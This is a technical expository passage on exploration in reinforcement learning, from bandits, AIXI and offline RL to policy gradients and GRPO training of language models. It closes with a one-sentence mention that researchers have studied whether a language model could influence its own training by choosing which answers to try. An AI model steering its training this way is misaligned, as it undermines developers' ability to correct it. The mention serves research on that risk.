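The seller in the pricing example is short-sighted because it considers only the next sale. A more careful seller would also consider what it could learn from each price and how much that knowledge would earn later. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild asked whether a seller who does this optimally is certain to learn the true demand eventually. According to Harrison and colleagues, he found that a seller with a finite list of prices is not, in general, certain to learn it. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that Rothschild treated pricing as a bandit problem, like choosing between slot machines. McLennan showed in 1984 that an optimal seller who can charge any price in a range may also fail to learn the true demand.

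Both results assume that the seller discounts future profits. An experiment lowers profit now, and what the seller learns from it can raise profit only later. Once the seller thinks a better price is unlikely enough, the expected discounted gain is smaller than the cost of experimenting. The optimal policy is then to stop experimenting, even though the seller knows that a better price might exist.

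*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* contains an example in which the numbers are easy to follow. An agent has two actions. The safe action always pays 0.5. The uncertain action pays nothing before some unknown step *i* and pays 1 at every step from *i* onward. The agent's prior gives probability ½ to the possibility that this action never pays, and divides the other half among the possible starting steps:

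$$w(i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that earning a reward *r* at every step forever is worth *r*. An agent that never tries the uncertain action therefore has a value of 0.5.

Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action once, at step 0. With probability ¼, it receives a reward of 1, knows that the action will go on paying, and has a value of 1. With probability ¾, it receives nothing and returns to the safe action. This costs it the first step's reward and leaves a value of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The plan as a whole is worth

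$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

This is more than 0.5, so the best plan must include some exploration.

Now suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. Before the trial, the later starting steps had a total probability of 1/204, against ½ for "never". Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 1/103 for a later start and 102/103 for "never". The agent considers trying once more. If the action never pays, the attempt again leaves a value of at most 0.45. If it does start to pay, the value can't exceed 1. The plan is therefore worth at most

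$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than the 0.5 from the safe action, even though the calculation assumes the best possible outcome whenever the uncertain action gives any reward. Waiting doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing new while it takes the safe action. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected discounted reward under its own beliefs, will therefore never try the uncertain action again. If that action starts to give reward at step 200, the agent will receive half the available reward from then on.

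A more patient agent would continue for longer. Repeating the calculation for a failed attempt at step *t* with discount factor γ shows that further attempts are not worthwhile if

$$t + 2 > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, a failure at step 9 is enough, and with γ = 0.999 the same argument applies from step 999. Greater patience delays the end of exploration but doesn't prevent it for any fixed γ below 1. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), identifies an exception when the horizon isn't fixed. In ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without bound, so that the agent cares about an ever longer stretch of the future.

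Bayes-optimal stopping leads to the same asymmetry as bad luck. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* models individuals who learn whether an environment is worth exploring. Even under the optimal learning rule, many individuals become too pessimistic and very few become too optimistic, because cautious individuals gain less information. Making the rule more optimistic lowers the average payoff, so permanent pessimism in a learner isn't enough to show that it reasons badly.

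### AIXI and the influence of its prior

A learner could start with a much broader set of hypotheses than a list of starting steps. For example, AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is an idealised Bayesian agent whose prior gives positive probability to every computable environment. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it shows what Bayesian reasoning can achieve without limits on computation.

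Hutter conjectured that AIXI was asymptotically optimal in the weak sense, meaning on average over time. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his paper *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* extends the result to any static prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the central idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way. AIXI does balance them, but it does so to maximise expected reward under its prior, which does not require finding the best policy in every environment.

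In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take an arbitrary computable policy π, such as "always take the lift", and construct a prior under which AIXI keeps following it. They start with an ordinary universal prior, ξ, and define an environment, ν, that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The "dogmatic" prior mixes ν and ξ in the proportion 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number, so ν starts with probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.

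While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent deviates, it expects at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times 1 < \varepsilon$$

The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it is about 99% sure that any deviation from π leads to permanent ruin, and it would accept almost any other outcome instead. A robot with this prior could ride the lift for a million years without becoming any less sure that taking the stairs leads to ruin. The prior still gives positive probability to every computable environment, including those in which taking the stairs earns a high reward.

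Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that counts only the rewards from its first *m* steps. Under this prior, the agent's actions have no effect on the rewards it expects in those steps, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. They acknowledge that this construction is unnatural and has to be redesigned if the agent's lifetime increases. The existence of the dogmatic prior shows that a guarantee for AIXI requires assumptions about the prior beyond positive probability for every computable environment. It doesn't show that a reasonable prior would cause the same paralysis, because the dogmatic prior is also deliberately perverse.

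Pure prediction does not have this problem, because a program that predicts a sequence sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, and so collects evidence against its errors. In the theory of universal prediction, replacing one standard universal prior with another changes the number of errors only by a constant. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes just as reliably, but Leike and Hutter point out that it generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes.

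*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate the problem. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again, so it sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely. This would eventually get the robot onto the stairs, but it would also lead the robot to try actions that could destroy it. For this reason, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* describes AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable in a dangerous world.

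### When varied circumstances explore for the agent

There are practical reasons to learn greedily, without deliberate exploration. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration can put today's users at risk to benefit later ones, and that an online shop can't force its customers to try an unpopular product. Large experiments have also given mixed results, with greedy learners doing well in some settings. This raises the question of which problems allow a greedy learner to succeed.

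Slivkins and colleagues answer it exactly for problems with a finite list of possible reward functions, each of which assigns an average reward to every arm. The greedy learner knows the list. At each step, it picks the function that best fits the data so far and plays the arm that is best under that function. Whether it succeeds depends on the existence of a "decoy", an alternative function with two properties:

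- its best arm is not the best arm in reality, and
- that arm's average reward is the same under the decoy as in reality.

In the slot machine example, A pays 0.5 on average and B pays 0.6. A function that assigns 0.5 to A and 0.4 to B is a decoy, because a learner using it plays A, and A's average payout matches the prediction. If the learner knew that the two averages add up to 1.1, this function would not be on the list, and the learner could infer from A's average payout that B pays 0.6.

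If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret grows only logarithmically with time. If there is one, a learner that starts with one sample of each arm has a positive probability of playing the decoy's best arm forever, so its expected regret grows linearly. This probability may be very small, and the general lower bound for it shrinks exponentially as reward functions become harder to tell apart. Greedy learning's success without decoys is weak evidence in its favour, because any algorithm succeeds there if it stops playing an arm once it has confidently determined the arm's average reward and that another arm is better.

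Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are common and that greedy learning fails for almost all instances of several standard bandit problems, including those in which rewards are a linear function of the arm's features. Greedy learning can do better in contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information about the situation before each choice. Slivkins and colleagues credit Kannan and colleagues (2018) and Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021), among others, with near-optimal regret bounds for this setting, but these bounds rely on linear rewards and varied contexts.

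The delivery robot shows how variety can help. Suppose the stairs save $3 - 0.5w$ minutes for a parcel of *w* kilograms, but the robot's current estimate is $1 - 0.5w$. The stairs are faster for every parcel under 6 kilograms, but the robot takes them only with parcels under 2. On those trips it saves two minutes more than predicted, on average. Because one formula covers all weights, what it learns from light parcels also corrects its estimate for heavier ones, so it starts carrying those up the stairs too, without being programmed to explore.

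The robot would never take the stairs, and so would never correct its formula, if all its parcels weighed between 3 and 5 kilograms or if its initial estimate were so low that no parcel justified the stairs. The formula's shape also matters. If the robot assumed only that parcels of similar weight have similar delivery times, it would learn little about heavy parcels from its data on light ones. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning again fails in almost all instances of contextual problems with this weaker structure. The dice in backgammon may therefore help a greedy player most when its evaluation formula generalizes from one position to another.

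### Data that follow the current estimates

When Q-learning uses a formula instead of a table, data from a policy that ignores the current estimates can make it fail. One example is a task with one state, two actions, no rewards and γ = 0.9. The formula estimates the actions' values as θ and 2θ, and learning adjusts only θ, whose correct value is 0. When θ is positive, the second action looks better, so the target for every update is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ.

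An agent that chooses between the actions at random pulls θ in both directions. The first action's estimate, θ, is below the target, and the second action's estimate, 2θ, is above it. Each error counts in proportion to the action's coefficient in the formula, so the average change in θ is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times (1.8\theta - \theta) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times (1.8\theta - 2\theta) = 0.2\,\theta$$

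The estimate therefore grows without limit, even though the agent tries both actions infinitely often. If the agent instead always takes the action that looks better, only the second action's error remains. The average change is then −0.4θ, so the data from these greedy choices shrink θ towards its correct value.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, study this effect for linear formulas in general. They call a training policy "oblivious" if it does not depend on the current estimates. In a one-parameter example, they show that under such a policy Q-learning may have no solution to approach, or its estimates may grow without bound from some starting points. They also study a policy that usually takes the actions that look best but sometimes acts at random. Under this policy, the estimates stay bounded and at least one solution exists if the random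 share is small enough, the preference for the best-looking action is strong enough, and purely random behaviour would produce sufficiently varied data.

Bounded estimates need not converge to the right answer. Mehta and Meyn construct a task with two parameters in which the formula can represent the optimal values exactly, but the learning equations have two solutions. In ten simulated runs from the same starting estimates, one run approached a different solution from the other nine. Their policy keeps a small amount of random exploration, so the stability result doesn't show that a purely greedy agent would be stable.

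## How far the data must overlap with good behaviour

A learner that needs only one good policy needs data on the states and actions that a good policy would visit, not on every action in every state. Coverage is the degree to which the data contain those states and actions. Researchers can prove bounds that loosen gradually as coverage gets worse, whereas the Q-learning theorem's condition on visits either holds or fails.

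### Measuring the overlap

Fixed data are the simplest case. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent receives a finished dataset, such as the logs of an older robot, and has to produce a policy without trying anything itself. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that an entry in the dataset has state *s* and action *a*. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a policy π would spend on that pair, with later steps counting for less if there is a discount factor. The concentrability coefficient of π is the largest ratio between the two:

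$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Suppose the target policy always takes the stairs. The older robot reached the foot of the stairs as often as the target policy would, but climbed them on only 1% of those visits. The ratio for the stairs is 1/0.01, or 100, so the learner needs about 100 times as many entries from the older robot's logs as from the target policy's own logs to learn the same amount about the stairs. If the older robot never climbed the stairs, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound, as with the two buildings that produce identical records.

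Ratios multiply along a route. If the target policy makes five particular turns in a row, and the older robot made each of them one time in ten, the ratio at the last turn is 100,000. Coverage can therefore be very poor even if no single action is rare in the states where the target policy takes it.

Much of the older theory required the data to cover every policy well, meaning that even the largest $C^\pi$ had to be small. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) assume only that the coefficient of an optimal policy, $C^*$, is finite. If the logs contain nothing about the roof, the largest $C^\pi$ is infinite, because some policy goes there, but $C^*$ is unaffected as long as good deliveries don't pass over the roof. Under this weaker assumption, the learner needs some way to keep a mistaken estimate from leading it to the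 roof.

### Lowering each estimate by its uncertainty

The obvious method, choosing the action with the highest value estimated from the data, can fail when the data contain few trials of some actions. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this with slot machines. The best machine always pays 0.5, and each of the others pays 1 with probability ¼ and otherwise nothing. Suppose the data contain 980 plays of the best machine and one play of each of 20 others. With probability 99.7%, at least one of those 20 plays paid 1. The learner then chooses a machine that paid 1 on its only play, and from then on earns 0.25 less per play, on average, than it would from the best machine.

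More data does not always reduce the expected loss. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for any dataset size of at least 500 plays, they can construct a problem where the best arm makes up over 90% of the data and the expected loss is still close to 0.3. They have to make the other arms rarer as the dataset grows.

Pessimism solves this problem by lowering each estimate by its uncertainty before comparing them. For an arm that appears *N(a)* times in the data, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract

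$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where *A* is the number of arms and δ is the accepted probability of error. With δ = 0.001, this lowers the best arm from 0.5 to 0.43 and a lucky arm from 1 to −1.31, so the learner picks the best arm. The remaining loss is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for *N* entries in total, ignoring logarithms. The same argument works for any arm that the data cover, whether or not it is the best one.

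In tasks with many steps, an error about a late action also affects the estimates of earlier ones. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, handle this by working backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step *h*, they estimate an action's reward plus the value of the next state, subtract a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and keep the action with the highest result. The margin must be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the estimation error everywhere. Their bound on the shortfall of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is then

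$$V^* - V_{\hat\pi} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

where *H* is the number of steps and the average is over the path of the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

The proof compares what the learned policy will earn with its lowered estimate. No lowered estimate is too high, so the policy earns at least that much. The learner chose the policy with the highest lowered estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the optimal policy's. The optimal policy's estimate is too low by at most twice the margin at each step, once for the possible error and once for the subtraction. Uncertainty about the roof doesn't affect this comparison because the optimal policy doesn't go there.

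Suppose a robot uses its logs to estimate the value of three routes. The lift is worth 0.59 with a margin of 0.01, the stairs 0.75 with a margin of 0.10, and a goods hoist 0.90 with a margin of 0.80. The hoist's estimate comes from a single lucky ride. Subtracting the margins gives lowered values of 0.58, 0.65 and 0.10, so the robot takes the stairs. If the margin for the stairs were 0.25, their lowered value would be 0.50 and the robot would take the lift. The stairs might still be the better route, but the robot would lose at most twice their margin, or 0.5, by not taking them.

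This pessimism reverses the optimism in R-MAX and UCRL2. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign flipped. An optimistic learner that overrates the hoist will ride it and discover the error, but an offline learner cannot correct its estimate this way before somebody deploys its policy. An overestimate therefore does more harm than an underestimate in the offline case.

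Pessimism guarantees only that the algorithm will do nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. If a robot's data contain ten thousand lift rides and nothing on the stairs, that policy takes the lift. Jin and colleagues prove their bound without assuming coverage, but the bound is large when the optimal path is missing from the data, because the margins along that path are large. They also prove that, in MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

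For general MDPs with *S* states, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the expected shortfall by

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

again ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. To bring the bound down to 1, the learner needs 20 million entries if $C^*$ is 2 and a billion if it is 100.

It also helps to know who produced the data. If more than half of all plays are of the best arm, the learner can ignore the rewards and copy the most frequent choice, and its expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of plays. If less than half are, copying can fail completely, while the pessimistic method still works. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the pessimistic method's penalty gives the best possible rate in both cases for slot machines.

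### Choosing the data-collecting policy in advance

The bounds above take the dataset as given. In medicine or driving, someone may have to approve a data-collecting policy before anyone knows how the environment responds to it. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many episodes such a policy needs if its designer chooses it as well as possible but cannot change it along the way. For *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, they prove that in the worst case the number is at least of order

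$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the acceptable shortfall. Their worst case is a combination lock. For a lock with 20 states and two buttons, the numerator is 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. R-MAX could open such a lock within 230 steps because it used each discovery to decide what to try next, and a policy fixed in advance can't do this.

A uniformly random policy is the best choice in the worst case. If the policy presses the left button nine times in ten, the numerator rises from 2¹⁹ to 10¹⁹, because the right-hand button might be the correct one in every state. Xiao and colleagues also show that a simple method, which estimates the transition probabilities from random episodes and plans with them, needs only a few extra factors of *S*, *A* and the length of the horizon more episodes than the lower bound.

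Xiao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, getting within ε of optimal still takes exponentially many episodes even when the data-collecting policy is already within 2ε. For example, suppose a robot has a reliable delivery route worth 0.9 and a secret combination of actions worth 1. It could make deliveries along that route for years and learn nothing about the combination.

These results don't contradict the guarantees for pessimism. Those guarantees describe how well a learner does if $C^*$ is small, while Xiao and colleagues show that nobody can ensure a small $C^*$ in an unknown environment by choosing a policy beforehand. They also object that benchmarks for offline learning mostly use data from noisy versions of near-optimal policies, which they consider an unrealistic way to collect data. Such data favour pessimistic methods because they cover good behaviour well.

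The exponent is the smaller of *S* − 1 and *H*, so short tasks are manageable. With two actions and three steps, the numerator is at most 8. A simulator that can start in any state with any action also avoids the exponential growth, because the number of samples needed then grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. Xiao and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples is enough if the goal is the best average reward over unlimited time. A reward that takes extremely long to find still counts in full, since the delay doesn't affect the long-run average.

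### Two networks that learn from the same data

Theorems about tables don't show whether poor coverage causes trouble for neural networks. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this with pairs of agents playing Atari video games, a setup they called "tandem" learning. Both agents used Double DQN, a 2016 version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. The active agent learned from its own play. The passive agent had the same network design but different random starting weights, and it learned from the same batches of data in the same order. It played only so that the researchers could measure its performance.

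The passive agent generally did much worse than the active one, so good data were not all that mattered. Across 57 games, after 100 million steps of training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states that the active agent visited. Their value estimates tended to be similar for actions that the active agent usually took, but less so for other actions. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

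These data cover the active agent's policy almost perfectly, since that agent produced them. The passive agent fails for much the same reason as the learner that picks a slot machine after one lucky play. It has no penalty for uncertainty, so it can choose a rarely taken action whose value its network overestimates. The active agent can make the same error, but it then takes the action and collects data that correct the estimate.

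Ostrovski and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time, mostly in four games. Giving the passive network the active network's targets eliminated its overestimates but improved its performance only slightly. This suggests that the problem is not mainly due to errors spreading between estimates, which can happen because Q-learning's targets depend on other estimates. More random exploration by the active agent clearly helped the passive one, while extra training on the same data made it worse.

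In another version, the researchers trained one agent, copied its weights into a passive agent, and froze the original, which continued to play and supply data. The passive agent thus started with a good policy and learned from data produced by that policy. Its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they replaced Q-learning with SARSA or with a direct fit to the observed total rewards, so the cause was not the maximum in Q-learning's target. They concluded that the network generalizes badly to actions that are rare in the data, and that the resulting small errors lead the agent into states it has not learned to handle.

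The passive agent's performance gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. Pong was an exception throughout, perhaps because it has only three actions and few mistakes in it are irreversible.

The agents were simple by later standards, and Ostrovski and colleagues leave open the possibility that strong regularization (constraints that keep a network from fitting freely) could prevent the collapse. The pessimistic penalty is one such constraint. Theoretical work has since confirmed that coverage alone isn't enough when a formula or network replaces the table. According to *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems, results from 2021 and 2024 show that offline learning from a reasonable number of samples can be impossible even if the data cover all policies and the formula can represent the optimal values exactly.

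Existing proofs therefore usually also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function the formula can represent gives another function it can represent. The blog post calls this assumption strange because making the formula more flexible can violate it. Good data coverage is thus weaker evidence of how well a large network will perform than of how well a table will.

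### Policy gradients and where episodes start

An agent that collects its own data determines its own coverage, and the coverage changes as the agent learns. This is easiest to see in policy gradient methods, which are also widely used to train language models. They adjust the action probabilities directly, in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. In the standard "softmax" form, each state-action pair has a parameter θ(*s*,*a*), and the policy is

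$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

The rate at which the expected value *V* changes with each parameter is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\,\left[Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)\right]$$

Here *d(s)* is the discounted share of time that the current policy spends in state *s*, and the bracket is the action's advantage over the policy's average behaviour there. If the agent almost never visits a state or takes an action in it, the corresponding rate is close to zero and the policy barely changes, however large the advantage.

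This can trap the robot at a bad policy. Suppose every episode starts at the entrance, and the robot hasn't yet learned to leave the top of the stairs, so climbing them earns nothing. The method therefore shifts probability to the lift. The robot reaches the top of the stairs less and less often, and *d(s)* for that state goes to zero before it learns to walk on from there.

If some episodes start at the top of the stairs, this can't happen. The first step of an episode always has weight 1 − γ, so *d(s)* is at least 1 − γ times the probability of starting in *s*, whatever the policy does. For this reason, convergence proofs assume a start distribution that gives every state a positive probability. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, gave the first proof that the softmax method converges to an optimal policy when it uses the gradient alone.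 They measure the quality of the start distribution by the distribution mismatch coefficient:

$$D_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu_0(s)}$$

where $d^*(s)$ is the share of time that an optimal policy spends in *s*, and $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability that a training episode starts there. If an optimal policy spends 20% of its time in a corridor where 1% of the episodes start, the coefficient is at least 20. If no episode starts in the corridor, it is infinite.

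Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of updates for a closely related method, which changes the probabilities themselves instead of the parameters θ, by

$$\frac{D_\infty^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^6 \varepsilon^2}$$

up to a constant. For the plain softmax method, they prove convergence without a rate. When they add a penalty that keeps probabilities away from zero, they get a bound of the same kind with further factors of *S* and *A*. All these results assume exact gradients, as if the agent could average over infinitely many episodes at each update. They also prove that methods that follow the ordinary gradient can't avoid a dependence on the start distribution even then.

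The combination lock shows why. An agent that starts in the first of the 20 states and presses buttons at random almost never reaches the last one, so the gradient is tiny. If episodes start equally often in all 20 states, one in 20 begins where a single correct press earns the reward. Once the agent has learned that press, the second-to-last state becomes valuable, and so on back to the first. As with exploring starts, starting episodes in every state is easy in a simulator, but in a real building someone would have to place the robot on the staircase.

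The natural policy gradient is a variant that, when the policy is stored as a table, removes *d(s)* and $\pi(a \mid s)$ from the update and leaves only the advantage. Agarwal and colleagues show that it needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates, or 2,000 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, regardless of the number of states or where episodes start. But an exact update requires the true advantage of every action in every state, and an agent can't learn these without good coverage.

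### Slow learning even with good coverage

A start distribution that reaches every state ensures that the softmax method converges, but doesn't make it fast. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct MDPs in which the number of updates is at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\, S^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where η is the learning rate and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1 − γ). The agent has exact gradients, starts equally often in every state, initially chooses actions uniformly at random, and has at most three actions in each state. All these conditions are favourable, and the number of updates is what it takes merely to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07.

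The MDP contains a chain of key states, each dependent on earlier ones. Until the policy has improved in the earlier states, the best action in a later state looks bad, and its probability shrinks. When the action starts to look good, its gradient is multiplied by that small probability, so recovery is slow. In the proof, the time for each key state to converge is at least roughly the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If the first states take 1,000 updates, those two places later take at least about 32,000, and the next steps of two take 5.6 million and 13 billion.

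Li and colleagues designed the chain to produce this effect, and ordinary tasks may not resemble it. Because the natural policy gradient avoids the problem when gradients are exact, they suggest that their result helps explain why methods derived from it, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), work well in practice.

### Committing too early to a bad action

Real agents estimate gradients from the actions they happen to take, and with such estimates the natural policy gradient can fail permanently. Suppose the lift always earns 0.6 and the stairs always earn 0.8, and the robot initially chooses each with probability ½. After each delivery, this method raises the parameter of the chosen action by

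$$\eta\,\frac{r}{\pi(a)}$$

Dividing by $\pi(a)$ makes the estimate correct on average, because it compensates for how rarely the robot chooses some actions. But all rewards here are positive, so choosing any action makes the robot more likely to choose it again.

With η = 1, one lift ride raises the lift's probability from 0.5 to 0.77. A second ride raises it to 0.88 and a third to 0.93. The probability that the robot never takes the stairs is

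$$0.5 \times 0.77 \times 0.88 \times 0.93 \times \cdots \approx 0.29$$

The product stays above zero because the probability of choosing the stairs shrinks by nearly a constant factor with each ride. So in almost three cases out of ten, the robot rides the lift forever, even though the rewards are free of noise and its gradient estimates are correct on average. An unlucky order of choices is enough to cause this, whereas the greedy learner abandoned the better arm only after a run of bad payouts. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves in general that this method has a positive probability of choosing suboptimal actions forever.

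A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the average reward *v* that the current policy earns. The update becomes $\eta(r-v)/\pi(a)$. At the start, *v* is 0.7, so a lift ride changes the lift's parameter by (0.6 − 0.7)/0.5 = −0.2, which makes the robot less likely to choose the lift. Even when the robot already chooses the lift almost every time, another ride no longer makes that choice more likely.

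*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) shows that a baseline helps here by making the updates less aggressive, so that the probability of the best action never gets arbitrarily close to zero during a run. The paper proves that the expected shortfall then falls in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* updates. The usual explanation, that baselines make gradient estimates less noisy, can't account for this benefit, because the variance of the estimates is unbounded with or without a baseline.

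The constant in this bound is roughly proportional to 1/*c*², where *c* is the lowest probability that the best action has during the run. Nobody knows *c* in advance. If it falls to 0.001, the bound is about a million times larger than if it stays near 1. The proof also uses a baseline and learning rate calculated from the true average rewards, which a real agent would have to estimate. For MDPs with several states, Mei and colleagues again assume that an episode has a positive probability of starting in every state.

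### Trying everything eventually, with no deadline

REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient algorithm, doesn't divide by the action's probability. In a problem with a single state, it changes the parameters after each choice $a_t$ as follows:

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\, r\,\left(\mathbf{1}[a=a_t] - \pi(a)\right)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a=a_t]$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. As the lift's probability approaches 1, each further ride changes the parameters less. If the robot takes only the lift, the probability of the stairs eventually falls roughly as 1/*t* rather than exponentially. The sum of 1/*t* is infinite, so with probability 1 the robot will eventually take the stairs, even without added exploration. A GLIE rule with exploration probability *c*/*n* keeps making random choices for the same reason.

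Standard proofs require the learning rate to be small or decrease over time. *Small steps no more* (2025) showed that in bandits this kind of algorithm converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. For bandits with a linear formula in place of separate parameters, *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) showed that, under certain assumptions, the agent samples the best action infinitely often at any constant rate.

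*REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proves that REINFORCE converges at any constant learning rate in finite-horizon MDPs, extending an earlier result for bandits. The paper first proves that REINFORCE samples every action in a bandit infinitely often, whereas earlier results guaranteed this only for at least two actions. It also drops the assumption that no two actions have the same average reward, which earlier bandit proofs needed and which doesn't carry over to MDPs.

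In a finite-horizon MDP, every episode ends after a limited number of steps and a new one begins, so the theorem doesn't apply to a robot that has to stay in the shaft.

Robertson and colleagues prove that the agent samples every action infinitely often, but they don't bound how long it can take to try an action for the first time. Suppose the delivery robot uses REINFORCE with a learning rate of 10 and takes the lift first. The probability of the stairs drops from 0.5 to about 0.0025, and continues to fall as long as the robot takes the lift. The probability that it still hasn't tried the stairs is about 42% after another million deliveries, 24% after a billion and 13% after a trillion. This probability goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but too slowly for the guarantee to be useful in practice. A smaller learning rate shortens the wait in this example, but the theorem covers every constant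 rate.

Guarantees of learning by a set time need more assumptions. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* discusses coverability, the concentrability coefficient for the best possible data distribution, which measures how well that distribution covers all the policies under consideration. A small value means that some distribution would provide good data, but the learner doesn't know which one and has to find it by exploring.

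The blog post reports a proof that low coverability isn't enough to guarantee learning from a reasonable number of samples when the learner knows only a list of candidate policies. The post sums this up as "policy-based methods cannot explore", and therefore turns to problems in which the designer supplies starting states that already cover what the policies will visit. However, REINFORCE can explore without these starting states if it has unlimited time and a fresh start after every episode.

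## Language models trained on their own attempts

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each question begins a new episode, which provides the fresh starts that REINFORCE requires. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, too many for any model to try them all. Developers therefore begin reinforcement learning with a base model, which has already learned to predict human text. The answers this model tends to give determine which answers the training can reward.

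### Learning from a group of answers

For many problems in mathematics and programming, a simple program can check an answer by comparing it with the known solution or by running tests. Researchers call training with such a checker reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the model samples a group of answers to the same question, and the checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

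$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one is right, its $A_i$ is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

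If the model's chance of success on a question is 0.001, a group of 16 answers contains no success with probability 0.999¹⁶, or about 98.4%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, because every reward equals the average. The same is true of a group in which every answer is right. The model needs about 63 groups, on average, to produce its first success on this question, and about 62,500 if its chance of success is one in a million.

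A model may still improve on a question it always fails, because it also learns from other questions. But its own answers determine which questions provide a training signal, and researchers have studied whether a model could influence its training by choosing which answers to try.

### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

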